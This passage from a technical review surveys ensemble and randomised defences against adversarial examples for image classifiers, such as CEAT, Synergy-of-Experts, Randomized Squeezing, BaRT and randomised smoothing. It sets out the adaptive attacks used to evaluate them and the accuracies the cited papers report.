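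In a separate test with two-member ensembles, adversarial examples transferred between members more easily in the collaborative ensemble than in ADP, yet the collaborative ensemble was more robust, with 45.5% accuracy under attack against ADP's 42.9%. Its members each kept more than 41% accuracy when attacked directly, while ADP's kept 31% and 33%. Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members withstand direct ones. When they switched off the promoting and demoting between members, the collaborative ensemble's accuracy was still 43.3%, so learning from each other added 2.2 points.

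The method also has a detection mode, which drops the promoting between members and makes the demoting five times as strong. The members then give flat probabilities on adversarial examples and confident ones on clean images, so the system can flag any input whose prediction has high entropy. Clean accuracy with two ResNets rose from 84.5% to 91.0%. The detector reached an AUC of 0.934 against projected gradient descent even at a budget of 1/255.

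But the detection tests used only projected gradient descent and two close relatives, none of which is designed to keep the entropy low. A Carlini-Wagner attack with a large κ would probably be a harder test, because it optimizes for confident wrong answers.

### When one correct member is enough

A vote among three members fails if two are wrong, even when the third is right. In *Synergy-of-Experts* (2022), Cui, Zhang and colleagues proposed letting one member answer alone. If the system always chose the member with the lowest loss on the correct label, an attacker would have to fool all three. The paper proves that choosing this way is at least as accurate as voting, but the proof assumes that the correct label is available, which it isn't when the system is in use.

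Each member therefore has a second output, which estimates the probability that the member has given to the correct label. The ensemble returns the answer of the member with the highest estimate. The attacker can now succeed either by fooling every member or by raising the estimate of one that is wrong, so the defence depends heavily on whether these estimates remain accurate under attack.

In training, an adversarial example goes mainly to the member that already handles it best. The members minimise a smooth version of the smallest loss among them,

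−σ · ln Σⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ / σ),

where ℓⱼ is member j's loss and σ controls the smoothing. With losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0 and σ = 1, the three members receive about 75%, 20% and 5% of the training signal. This leaves each member free to specialise. The first phase uses examples made against individual members. A second phase attacks the whole system, following whichever member currently answers, to find perturbations that are not the worst for any one member but still fool them all.

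At ε = 0.03, Synergy-of-Experts kept 47.8% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 41.1% for DVERGE and 40.8% for ADP. Cui and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One targets the prediction while lowering the confidence estimate of the member that answers, and the other looks for a mismatch between confidence and correctness. The stronger attack reduced accuracy to 45.6%. Both minimise a weighted sum of two goals, an approach that had worked badly against detectors, so a better attack may exist. Under transferred attacks, with 30 attempts per image at the same budget, the advantage was small: the defence kept 75.1% accuracy and the next-best defence 74.4%.

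A later comparison ranked the methods in the opposite order. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. With averaged outputs, Synergy-of-Experts kept 32.7% accuracy, ADP 35.5% and DVERGE 39.2%. When the ensemble used the highest probability that any member gave each class, the figures were 18.4%, 27.7% and 35.2%. Synergy-of-Experts was designed for a different rule, so these results are better evidence about its members than about its way of choosing between them.

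### Why two members might beat one

Deng and Mu also offer a theory of why an ensemble of adversarially trained networks should be more accurate than one network. Adversarial training flattens the loss, so a network's output changes little between similar images. When two similar images belong to different classes, the network tends to give both the same label and so misclassifies at least one of them.

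They call two images xᵢ and xⱼ from different classes an ambiguous pair if

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ ≤ 1 / ( J · B · √( C(λ² − ξ) ) ).

C is the number of classes, λ limits the curvature of the loss, and B limits a quantity computed from the network's weights and activations. J, which is above 2, sets how close the images must be, and ξ is a constant no larger than λ². The theorem states that two members make fewer errors than one, on average over such pairs and the networks it covers.

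The proof assumes that the networks are multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, and stay within the limits λ and B. It also assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one image of the pair correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J and misclassifies the other with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. Classes that aren't competing for the top score must get low scores.

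The second assumption does most of the work, because it makes correct answers more confident than wrong ones. Here is an invented example with two classes and J = 5, so that the threshold is 0.7:

| Score for the correct class | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Member 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Each member gets one of the two images wrong, but their average gets both right. Averaging would not help if both members failed on the same image. If they failed on different images in half of such pairs, averaging would reduce the error rate from 50% to 25%.

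The theorem covers two perceptrons, and Deng and Mu list its extension to more members and other architectures as future work. It also concerns errors on particular images, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation of each image. It compares two networks with one from the same family, so it doesn't show whether adding a second network is a better use of computing power than enlarging the first.

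Their training method, **interactive global adversarial training (iGAT)**, tries to keep the assumption about confidence true. It starts from an existing ensemble, attacks it as a whole and shares out the resulting examples. A member's chance of receiving an example depends on its rank r by the probability it gives to the correct class:

2^(N − r) / (2^N − 1).

With eight members, the best-placed member receives the example about 50% of the time and the worst-placed 0.4% of the time. When the ensemble is wrong, a further penalty lowers the most confident prediction among its members.

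Under AutoAttack, iGAT raised ADP's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.4% and Synergy-of-Experts' from 32.7% to 34.5%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. The advertised improvement of "up to 17%" is ADP's relative gain under projected gradient descent, where its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.3%. In that setting, assigning examples at random gave 42.6%, and assigning them mostly to the weakest member gave 41.3%. This comparison supports sending an example to a member that can already nearly handle it, but Deng and Mu made it only with projected gradient descent.

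### Giving weight to the casting vote

In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which trains each member with more weight on images that the other members disagree about. Suppose an ensemble has members a, b and c. If b and c are both right about an image, the ensemble is probably right whatever a answers. If both are wrong, a can rarely correct the result. If only one is right, a's answer decides the result, so CEAT gives that image more weight when training a.

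A first version selected images by whether b and c gave different verdicts. It improved robustness but trained slowly, because an image's treatment changed abruptly whenever a verdict flipped. The final version uses the gap between their confidences. For an adversarial image x′, made against the whole ensemble, the weight is

exp( μ · |h_b(x′) − h_c(x′)| ),

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that b and c give to the correct class. With μ = 5, suppose that b gives 0.8 and c gives 0.2. The gap is 0.6 and the weight is e³, or about 20. If c had given 0.7 instead, the weight would be e^0.5, or about 1.6.

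The weight multiplies the squared distance between a's outputs on the adversarial and clean versions of the image, so a learns above all to stay stable where its peers disagree. The full loss for member a is

CE(f_a(x′), y) + λ · e^(λ|h_b(x) − h_c(x)|) · |f_a(x) − y|² + μ · e^(μ|h_b(x′) − h_c(x′)|) · |f_a(x′) − f_a(x)|².

The middle term does the same for clean images, pulling a's output towards the correct label. Raising λ favours clean accuracy, and raising μ is meant to favour robustness.

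The gap in confidence between b and c only roughly measures whether a has the casting vote. In a problem with two classes, b might give the correct class a probability of 0.51 and c might give it 0.49. They disagree, so a's vote decides the result, but the weight is only about 1.1. If b gives 0.95 and c gives 0.55, the weight is about 7, even though both are right and a's vote can't change the result.

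Li and colleagues compared CEAT with six other methods, using three ResNet-20 members each. LAFED makes the members' internal features less alike, and FASTEN reuses information from earlier stages of training. The pairs in brackets are the values of λ and μ:

| Method | Clean | Projected gradient descent | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 43.33% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 39.82% | 34.70% |
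| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 42.69% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 47.73% | 44.27% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 49.11% | 46.04% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 49.90% | 47.71% |
| CEAT (5, 1) | 89.14% | 52.07% | 51.06% | 46.74% |
| CEAT (1, 5) | 85.74% | 59.25% | 54.58% | 51.75% |

"CW" here means 20 steps of projected gradient descent on the Carlini-Wagner loss with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, not the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Assuming that AutoAttack used the same budget, the drop from the CW column to the AutoAttack column comes from images for which a successful perturbation existed but CW failed to find one. The drop is 7.3 points for ADP, or about one in six of the images that survived CW, compared with 2.8 points for CEAT (1, 5) and 2.2 for FASTEN. The ranking also depends on the attack, since ADP is slightly ahead of TRS under CW but three points behind it under AutoAttack.

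These ensembles all use adversarial training, which accounts for most of their robustness. Without it, ADP kept 0.1% accuracy under a 50-step attack, even at a smaller budget of 0.02. Adversarial training also accounts for most of CEAT's lead over its rivals. Li and colleagues removed CEAT's components one at a time and tested the results with projected gradient descent. Three members with plain adversarial training against the ensemble, without CEAT's additions, scored 56.4%, 5 points above FASTEN. Adding the distance between clean and adversarial outputs raised this to 59.7%. The exponential weight, which makes the members collaborate, then raised it to 60.5%. In the full method, which includes the term for clean images, the weight again added less than a point.

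Part of the gain also seems to depend on the attack. As μ increased, accuracy rose under projected gradient descent and a momentum variant but fell slightly under CW and AutoAttack. A stronger emphasis on disagreement thus seems to make the simpler attacks less effective without making the ensemble more robust. CEAT's lead over FASTEN is 7.8 points under projected gradient descent and 4.0 under AutoAttack.

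The remaining lead is substantial. Li and colleagues also added CEAT's weighted terms to each of the other six methods, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 9.5 points. CEAT itself reached about 53% with three ResNets of different depths, or with a fourth member. They didn't try an adaptive attack. An independent test would be useful, because 51.75%, if it holds up, would put three small networks well ahead of the much larger adversarially trained model from 2018, which kept about 44% under AutoAttack.

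Figures from different papers are hard to combine. With three ResNet members, ADP kept 17.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in Bui and colleagues' test and 36.05% in this one. The training settings differed, so only comparisons within a single test are very informative about the methods.

### Half a million members in one network

Collaboration takes a lot of computation as an ensemble grows, since every member may have to learn from every other. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by replacing each layer of a network with n copies that have different weights. A random gate opens one copy at a time. Each choice of gates gives a path through the network, and each path acts as a member of the ensemble. With L such layers, there are n^L paths. In ResNet-20, 19 layers are replaced, so two copies of each give 2¹⁹, or 524,288, paths.

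Each training step samples three paths. The method alters an image until one path's internal features for it resemble those of a different image, which exposes a weakness in that path. The other two paths then learn to label the altered image correctly. DVERGE uses the same kind of example but needs a separate network for each member.

There are fewer independent members than paths, because each layer has only two sets of weights and two random paths share about half of their layers on average. Accuracy under attack also varied little among eight randomly chosen ResNet-20 paths, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points.

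After training, the defender picks one path at random, fine-tunes it briefly on clean images and discards the rest. The attacker then faces a single fixed network, so the half-million paths do not enlarge the search space. Any benefit must come from what the chosen path learned in training. A network trained on adversarial examples made against itself had 69.8% accuracy under transferred attacks at 8/255. Adding the gates raised this to 70.3%, and letting the paths learn from one another raised it to 75.4%.

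Training took 10.9 hours, compared with 4.2 for ordinary adversarial training, 13.5 for DVERGE with three members and 49.3 for DVERGE with eight. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the single path classified 51.7% of images correctly under transferred attacks and 65.5% of clean images, compared with 49.7% and 61.6% for the best of three adversarially trained networks. Cai and colleagues concentrate on transferred attacks, so their results don't show that a path can replace adversarial training against a white-box attacker.

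### An ensemble or one larger model?

An ensemble of three networks takes about three times as much computation to run as one of its members, so a fair comparison needs a single model of the same total size. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, made that comparison with Wide ResNets, which are much larger than ResNet-20. To match two networks, they widened one by half, which gave it roughly the same number of parameters as the pair. These are the accuracies after 500 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255:

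| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Two networks, no adversarial training | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 44% |
| One network of double size, adversarial training | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarial training separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarial training as one model | 52% |

The two-network ensemble was 5 points more accurate under attack than the larger model, but only when the defender attacked and trained both networks as a single model. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 87% against 85%. Adding two more networks made little difference. Ensembles of two and four both had 52% accuracy under a 20-step attack, and the ensemble of four had 49.7% under the strongest attack that Grefenstette and colleagues tried.

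They also checked for gradient masking, which could arise because each member turns its logits into probabilities before the system averages them. When they averaged the logits instead, the ensemble of four still kept 48.7%, so masking of this kind probably doesn't explain the result. But all of these attacks used projected gradient descent, and the study predates AutoAttack.

Grefenstette and colleagues' results conflict with Bui and colleagues' view that the members must be robust on their own. When attacked separately, the four members had accuracies between 24% and 44%, compared with 49.7% for the ensemble. One member classified only 49% of clean images correctly. Training the members as one model had apparently let them specialise, as Synergy-of-Experts does on purpose. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, but they didn't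 test this. Deng and Mu later assumed something similar in their theorem.

The two studies also differ on which training method works better. In Bui and colleagues' test with two members, training each on its own adversarial examples gave 43.3%, and training the pair as one model gave 40.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues found that training the ensemble as one model was better by 5 points. The two studies used networks of very different sizes, and neither comparison used AutoAttack.

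Adding members can make an ensemble less robust. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) tested adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles with an attack that keeps adjusting how much weight it gives each member. At ε = 0.03, accuracy under attack was 42.7% with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% over the same range, so the larger ensembles may have traded some robustness for accuracy. AutoAttack's results were within about 0.1 points of the attacked accuracies, which suggests that it measures the robustness of adversarially trained ensembles well when they average probabilities. When the members voted instead, the reweighting attack left accuracy up to 1.7 points lower than AutoAttack did.

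The evidence for choosing an ensemble over a single network that uses the same amount of computation therefore comes mainly from one 2018 comparison. The main tests of the crossing collaborative ensemble, Synergy-of-Experts, iGAT and CEAT don't include a single adversarially trained network as large as the whole ensemble, so they can't show whether collaboration uses the extra computation better than a bigger model would.

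## Does randomness at test time make perturbations harder to find?

The members of an ordinary ensemble stay the same between queries, so an attacker who has copies of them can treat them as a single model. A randomised classifier picks its noise, crop or model at random each time it runs, so even an attacker who knows every parameter can't predict the next choice. To work reliably, a perturbation must therefore succeed for most of the possible choices, which Sharad and colleagues consider much harder than fooling the same defence without randomness.

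How much harder randomness makes the search depends on how much the sets of successful perturbations overlap between random draws. If they barely overlap, almost no perturbation will work on most draws, but if they are nearly identical, a perturbation made for a few draws will work on the rest. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large number of possible draws may not make attacks exponentially harder, because perturbations that work on a moderate number of draws often work on new ones. Attackers find such perturbations by averaging gradients over several draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

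### Where defenders put the randomness

Region-based classification adds randomness to the input. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. This relies on adversarial examples lying just past a decision boundary, so that most of their neighbours still get the correct label. A Carlini-Wagner attack produces such examples when κ = 0, but not when κ is large.

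Cropping-rescaling takes 30 random crops of the image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions on them. The crops move the perturbation to different positions, where it may no longer have the intended effect. The defender also trains the network on cropped images.

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that adds random noise before every convolutional layer and averages the network's predictions over several runs. About ten runs are enough. The network must be trained with the noise, since adding it only at test time cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to about 20%.

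Liu and colleagues tested the defence with an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack that took the randomness into account. The defended network's accuracy was 86.1% at c = 0.03, 67.2% at c = 0.1 and 34.8% at c = 0.2. An undefended network's accuracy was 8.9% at c = 0.03. Because c was fixed in each test, these figures mainly show that the attacker needed larger perturbations. Multi-step adversarial training did slightly better but took about ten times as long to train. Liu and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight, whereas *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) calls it non-negligible.

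Not all of this gain comes from unpredictability. For small noise with standard deviation σ, training on noisy inputs is approximately the same as minimising

ordinary loss + (σ²/2) · (total curvature of the loss with respect to the noise).

The second term makes the network smoother, and a smoother network is harder to fool even if the attacker knows every random value.

The defender can also draw a whole model at random. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of networks from different starting points and picked one for each query. Their attacker knows one network in the pool completely and none of the others. They also tried a cheaper method, which adds a little noise to the weights of a single network. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under the targeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, where clean accuracy is about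 84%:

| Model that classifies the image | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| One of ten, drawn at random | 81.6% | 78.9% | 72.9% | 58.9% |
| Majority vote of all ten | 87.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 63.7% |
| The attacked network with noisy weights | 69.7% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The majority vote involves no random choice and still did better than the random draw. The pool resisted the attack mainly because the attacker didn't have the other nine networks. The test is in effect a transfer attack, and it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker had the whole pool or trained a similar one. Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker target ten networks at once, then classified the images with another random ten from a pool of 100. The defence worked at κ = 0 but became less effective as κ rose, especially from 10 upwards.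 Noise on the weights gave almost no protection once the attacker aimed slightly past the boundary.

### A security game for randomised classifiers

Most of these tests use their own definition of success. Sharad and colleagues (2020) borrowed a game format from cryptography to write a single definition that covers both fixed and randomised classifiers. In their game, called "evasion under chosen-sample attacks", the attacker receives a perturbation budget ε, a set of natural images, a number of attempts N and either a full description of the classifier (white-box) or a partial one (grey-box).

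The attacker can submit any image to the classifier and see the label. To score, the attacker submits a natural image x, an altered version x′ and a target label. The classifier runs once on x′ with fresh randomness, and the attempt succeeds if the output is the target label and x′ is within the budget. Each natural image can be used only once, so an attacker can't get credit for trivial variations of one success. The success rate is the number of successes divided by N.

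A defence is effective against a given attack if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- the success rate at the same budget is much lower than without the defence, or
- the attack needs a much larger budget to reach the same success rate.

The definition gives no threshold for "much". It also leaves out computing time, unless the attack has a fixed limit on steps. Each image counts only once, so an attacker gains nothing in the game by resubmitting a failed image, although a real service might well allow resubmission.

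### Randomized Squeezing, step by step

Sharad and colleagues' own defence adds noise to feature squeezing, which removes unneeded detail from an image before classifying it:

1. The defender chooses a noise level δ between 0 and 1, on a scale where pixel values also run from 0 to 1. The classifier needs no retraining.
2. For each new image, the system draws a secret key and uses it to start a random number generator.
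3. It adds a separate random value between −δ and +δ to every colour value of every pixel.
4. It raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.
5. It squeezes the noisy image, either by rounding to fewer colour levels or by smoothing each pixel using others in the image.
6. It classifies the result once, without a vote.

Without noise, a squeezer that rounds greyscale pixels to black or white at 0.5 turns a pixel with a value of 0.45 black, and an attacker who raises the value to 0.55 is certain to turn it white. With δ = 0.2, the original pixel becomes white 37.5% of the time and the altered one 62.5% of the time, so the attacker's change makes white more likely but no longer guarantees it. But the noise also turns many unaltered pixels the wrong colour, which is why a large δ reduces clean accuracy.

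### Results against an attacker who doesn't know the defence

The grey-box attacker here knows the classifier fully but nothing about the squeezing or the noise. The tests used 100 adversarial images for each attack and ran the defence 200 times. The ImageNet results at δ = 0.1 are below. "CW" is the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the next class in the list, and "all" is the average over nine attacks.

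| Squeezer | CW, no noise | CW, noise | All, no noise | All, noise | Clean, no noise | Clean, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 79.1% | 2.8% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| 5-bit colour | 68% | 79.5% | 30.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| 4-bit colour | 84% | 79.1% | 52.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 | 81% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 57.0% |
| Median smoothing, 3 × 3 | 77% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 52.5% |
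| Non-local smoothing | 87% | 81.1% | 57.1% | 68.7% | 65.4% | 64.5% |

Noise helped a lot when the squeezer was weak. With 5-bit colour, it more than doubled average accuracy under attack. With median smoothing, it lowered accuracy under all six versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, probably because the smoothing had already removed most of the perturbation and the noise only made the images harder to recognise. Noise still helped against cruder attacks. With 2 × 2 smoothing, it raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 22% to 53.4%.

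On ImageNet, squeezing adds very little once the noise is present. Noise alone gave 64.0% accuracy on clean images, at least as good as either colour squeezer, and 67.8% under attack, within about a point of the best result.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 to 9.6 points. These figures are rough because the noisy tests used only 200 clean images. The CIFAR-10 tests used 10,000, and at δ = 0.05 the drop ranged from 0.3 points with non-local smoothing to 11.8 with 4-bit colour. On MNIST, noise improved average accuracy under attack for only one of the three squeezers. Sharad and colleagues conclude that well-chosen noise helps against grey-box attacks without much loss of accuracy, but their results support this only for some combinations of dataset and squeezer.

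### Results against an attacker who does know it

For the white-box test, Sharad and colleagues picked 100 ImageNet images at random and gave each a random target class. They attacked cropping-rescaling, region-based classification and Randomized Squeezing, adapting the attack to each defence. They used expectation over transformation to handle the crops, and backward pass differentiable approximation to handle the squeezing step in Randomized Squeezing, which rounded images to fewer colour levels. Their version of region-based classification ran the network on one noisy copy of each image instead of taking a vote over 10,000.

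All three defences fell. As the attack continued, the average probability that the classifier gave to the target class approached 1 in every case, but randomness slowed it down. Without randomness, the attack reached a target probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. With it, reaching even 0.6 took longer:

| Defence | Iterations to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Cropping-rescaling, three crop sizes | about 20, 35 and 50 |
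| Region-based classification, δ = 0.1 | about 35 |
| Region-based classification, δ = 0.2 | about 100 |
| Randomized Squeezing, δ = 0.1 | about 45 |
| Randomized Squeezing, δ = 0.2 | about 140 |

The perturbations needed for high-confidence examples also grew, from a normalised L2 size below 0.02 without randomness to above 0.025 at δ = 0.1 and above 0.035 at δ = 0.2.

Sharad and colleagues call the attacker's task "moderately harder" and suggest that this may be enough when the attacker has little time or can make only small changes. The point about small changes is stronger because it fits their own definition of an effective defence. The point about time applies to few attackers. The original Carlini-Wagner attack can take 200,000 steps on one image, so 140 is a small number for anyone who can prepare the image in advance, though it might matter to someone who has to alter live video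 frame by frame. The 140 also comes from twice the noise level that Sharad and colleagues recommend for ImageNet, so a defender would have to give up more clean accuracy to get it.

### A barrage of random transforms

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the barrage of random transforms (BaRT), which applies several randomly chosen image transformations in random order. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes among them, each with random settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of ordered sequences of k transformations out of n as n!/(n − k)!. Choosing five out of ten gives 30,240 sequences, before counting the settings. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

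Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and found that the original test was flawed because it used small neural networks as smooth approximations of the transformations. Each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the networks couldn't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an attack using these networks left BaRT with 52.3% accuracy. Treating the transformations as if they made no change on the backward pass reduced accuracy to 36.5%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.2%.

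They then built the strongest version they could from 33 transformations, with settings tuned automatically for robustness, and designed a better attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard expectation over transformation | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. Against a random classifier, that mistake may be luck. The standard attack did badly because its gradients varied too much from draw to draw. Under simplifying assumptions, the error of a noisy search after T steps shrinks in proportion to

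1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures the variation between gradients. Once the second term dominates, halving σ cuts the number of steps needed to a quarter.

The new attack therefore averages the logits over the draws before computing the loss, which is the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. It also borrows a technique from transfer attacks, on the reasoning that unseen draws are like unseen models, and combines several kinds of momentum. All three changes mattered. Momentum alone left 23% accuracy on Imagenette, and the other two changes without it left 51%.

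BaRT's randomness made the search much longer. The new attack needed over 1,000 iterations before accuracy levelled off, whereas about ten usually come close to the best result on a fixed model. But the defender faces the same difficulty when using adversarial training, which has to run an attack repeatedly. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 iterations per training example, and the trained defence kept 8.7% accuracy on Imagenette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1% and 45.3% for ordinary adversarial training without random transformations.

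### When averaging is the wrong attack

Averaging gradients can also fail when the attacker knows every possible draw. A randomised ensemble picks one of its members for each input, so with two members the attacker can compute the average loss exactly. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues used an attack on this average loss to test an ensemble of two networks, one with ordinary adversarial training and the other trained on adversarial examples made against the first. The ensemble appeared about 15 points more robust than a single network.

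*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains why following the average gradient can make a randomized ensemble look more robust than it is. Suppose the decision boundaries of two members lie in perpendicular directions, each at a distance of 0.8ε from the image. A step of length ε towards one boundary fools that member, and therefore the ensemble half the time. The average gradient points halfway between the two directions, so a step of the same length along it moves only 0.71ε towards each boundary. This fools neither member, and the ensemble looks perfectly robust.

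Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. It estimates each member's nearest boundary, moves the perturbation towards it, and keeps the change only if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. With two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the averaged attack left 61.1% accuracy and ARC left 40.7%. A single adversarially trained network kept 45.7%, so adding the second network made the system easier to fool. Restarting the averaged attack from ten random points didn't help, because it was still maximising the wrong quantity. When they picked at random among three DVERGE networks, ARC lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 14.9%.

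Their later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, works out when random choice can help. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each of two members fail. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but has no single perturbation that fools both. Random choice beats the better member if and only if

P > |η₁ − η₂|.

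The best policy is then to pick each member half the time, which gives an error rate under attack of

½ (η₁ + η₂ − P).

If η₁ is 0.5, η₂ is 0.6 and P is 0.2, the error rate is 0.45, slightly lower than the first member's 0.5. If P is 0.05, the defender should always use the first member. Pinot and colleagues' second network had an η of 1, because an attacker could always fool it directly, so the difference between the members was too large for random choice to help.

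The gain also has a theoretical limit. With two members, the error rate can't fall below half the weaker member's rate or the better member's full rate, whichever is smaller. Two members that each fail on 50% of images can reach 25% at best, and only if no perturbation fools both. Perturbations transfer between models too often for that to be realistic. The paper proposes a training method based on these results, BARRE, and reports robustness similar to that of adversarial training and of ensembles that run every member. Its claimed advantage is that the system needs less computation, because it runs only one member per image.

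### What an attacker gains by trying again

All these accuracies describe a single submission, or an average over separate submissions. An attacker who needs only one mistake can send the same image repeatedly, without computing anything in between. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. How much repetition helps, by the formula 1 − p^N, depends heavily on the chance p of a correct answer:

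| Chance of a correct answer on each try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | almost 100% | 7 |

A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. Suppose a randomised classifier is right 90% of the time on each of 100 altered images. If the defender fixes the random values once, the classifier will get about 90 of the images right, however often the attacker resubmits them. If the defender draws new values for each submission and the attacker submits each image 20 times, the classifier will get only about 12 of the images right every time.

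The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. If the classifier were always right on 90 images and always wrong on the other ten, fresh randomness would make no difference. Sharad and colleagues' MNIST results suggest a less favourable distribution. Each adversarial image either always succeeded or always failed without noise, but many succeeded some of the time once noise was added, which a persistent attacker can exploit.

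Voting over many draws makes it harder, but not impossible, for an attacker to get a mistake by resubmitting the same image. Suppose there are two classes and each draw is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 101 draws is then right about 98% of the time, and the attacker needs about 35 submissions for an even chance of a mistake. If each draw is right 90% of the time, the vote almost never fails. Resubmitting therefore works mainly on images where the vote is close. In tests on CIFAR-10, Lucas and colleagues found that a fixed version of a noise-and-vote classifier withstood repeated tries better than the random version, even with 100 draws per vote.

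### Does the randomness itself add anything?

Lucas and colleagues tested whether fixing the random values makes a defence easier to attack with gradients, using white-box attacks on three CIFAR-10 defences. For the noise-and-vote classifier, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five draws. The same was true of a defence that adds noise and then cleans up the image by nudging it towards more typical ones. The robustness came from the voting in the first defence and the clean-up in the second, neither of which has to be random.

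The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Some unpredictability hindered this attack, but a cycle of three patterns is a small search space. A better attack might lower all these figures, since early attacks on diffusion defences sometimes used incorrect gradients.

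*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing randomness from a classifier. The defender draws t sets of random values in advance and always returns the majority label over them. The paper proves that the resulting classifier can retain the performance of the random one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from broken defences that randomness rarely helps unless the design gives a principled reason for it. Fixed random values that the defender keeps secret are different because they act as a key.

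Fixed defences are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues search a small one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image by trying points on a grid, then check whether gradient attacks find the same vulnerable images. On an undefended network, one run of projected gradient descent found 92% of the images that any method could break. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence with a deliberately jagged loss, the same attack found 63%, while the grid found 95%. The defence had mostly hidden the adversarial examples from gradient methods without removing them.

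### Randomness with a proof

Randomised smoothing, the source of CEAR's certificate, is also the noise-and-vote classifier in Lucas and colleagues' tests. It resembles region-based classification but uses Gaussian noise, which makes a proof possible. Moving an image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change greatly. If the winning label has a share p of the votes at the original image, its share at the altered image is at least

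Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.3 can lower the share to 75% at worst. Only at the certified radius, about 0.64 for these values, can it fall to 50%.

This guarantee holds however long the attacker searches, even if they know the network, the noise level and the whole procedure, because no perturbation within the radius changes the true majority. The random draws only estimate that majority. Randomised smoothing therefore removes adversarial examples near an image, whereas cropping, random self-ensemble and Randomized Squeezing offer no proof that any image is safe.

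Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the noise in advance, where the attacker knows it, invalidates the certificate. The fixed noisy copies are no longer a fair sample, and the attacker could in principle look for a perturbation that works against those copies. In their tests, however, fixing the noise made no visible difference to how well attacks worked.

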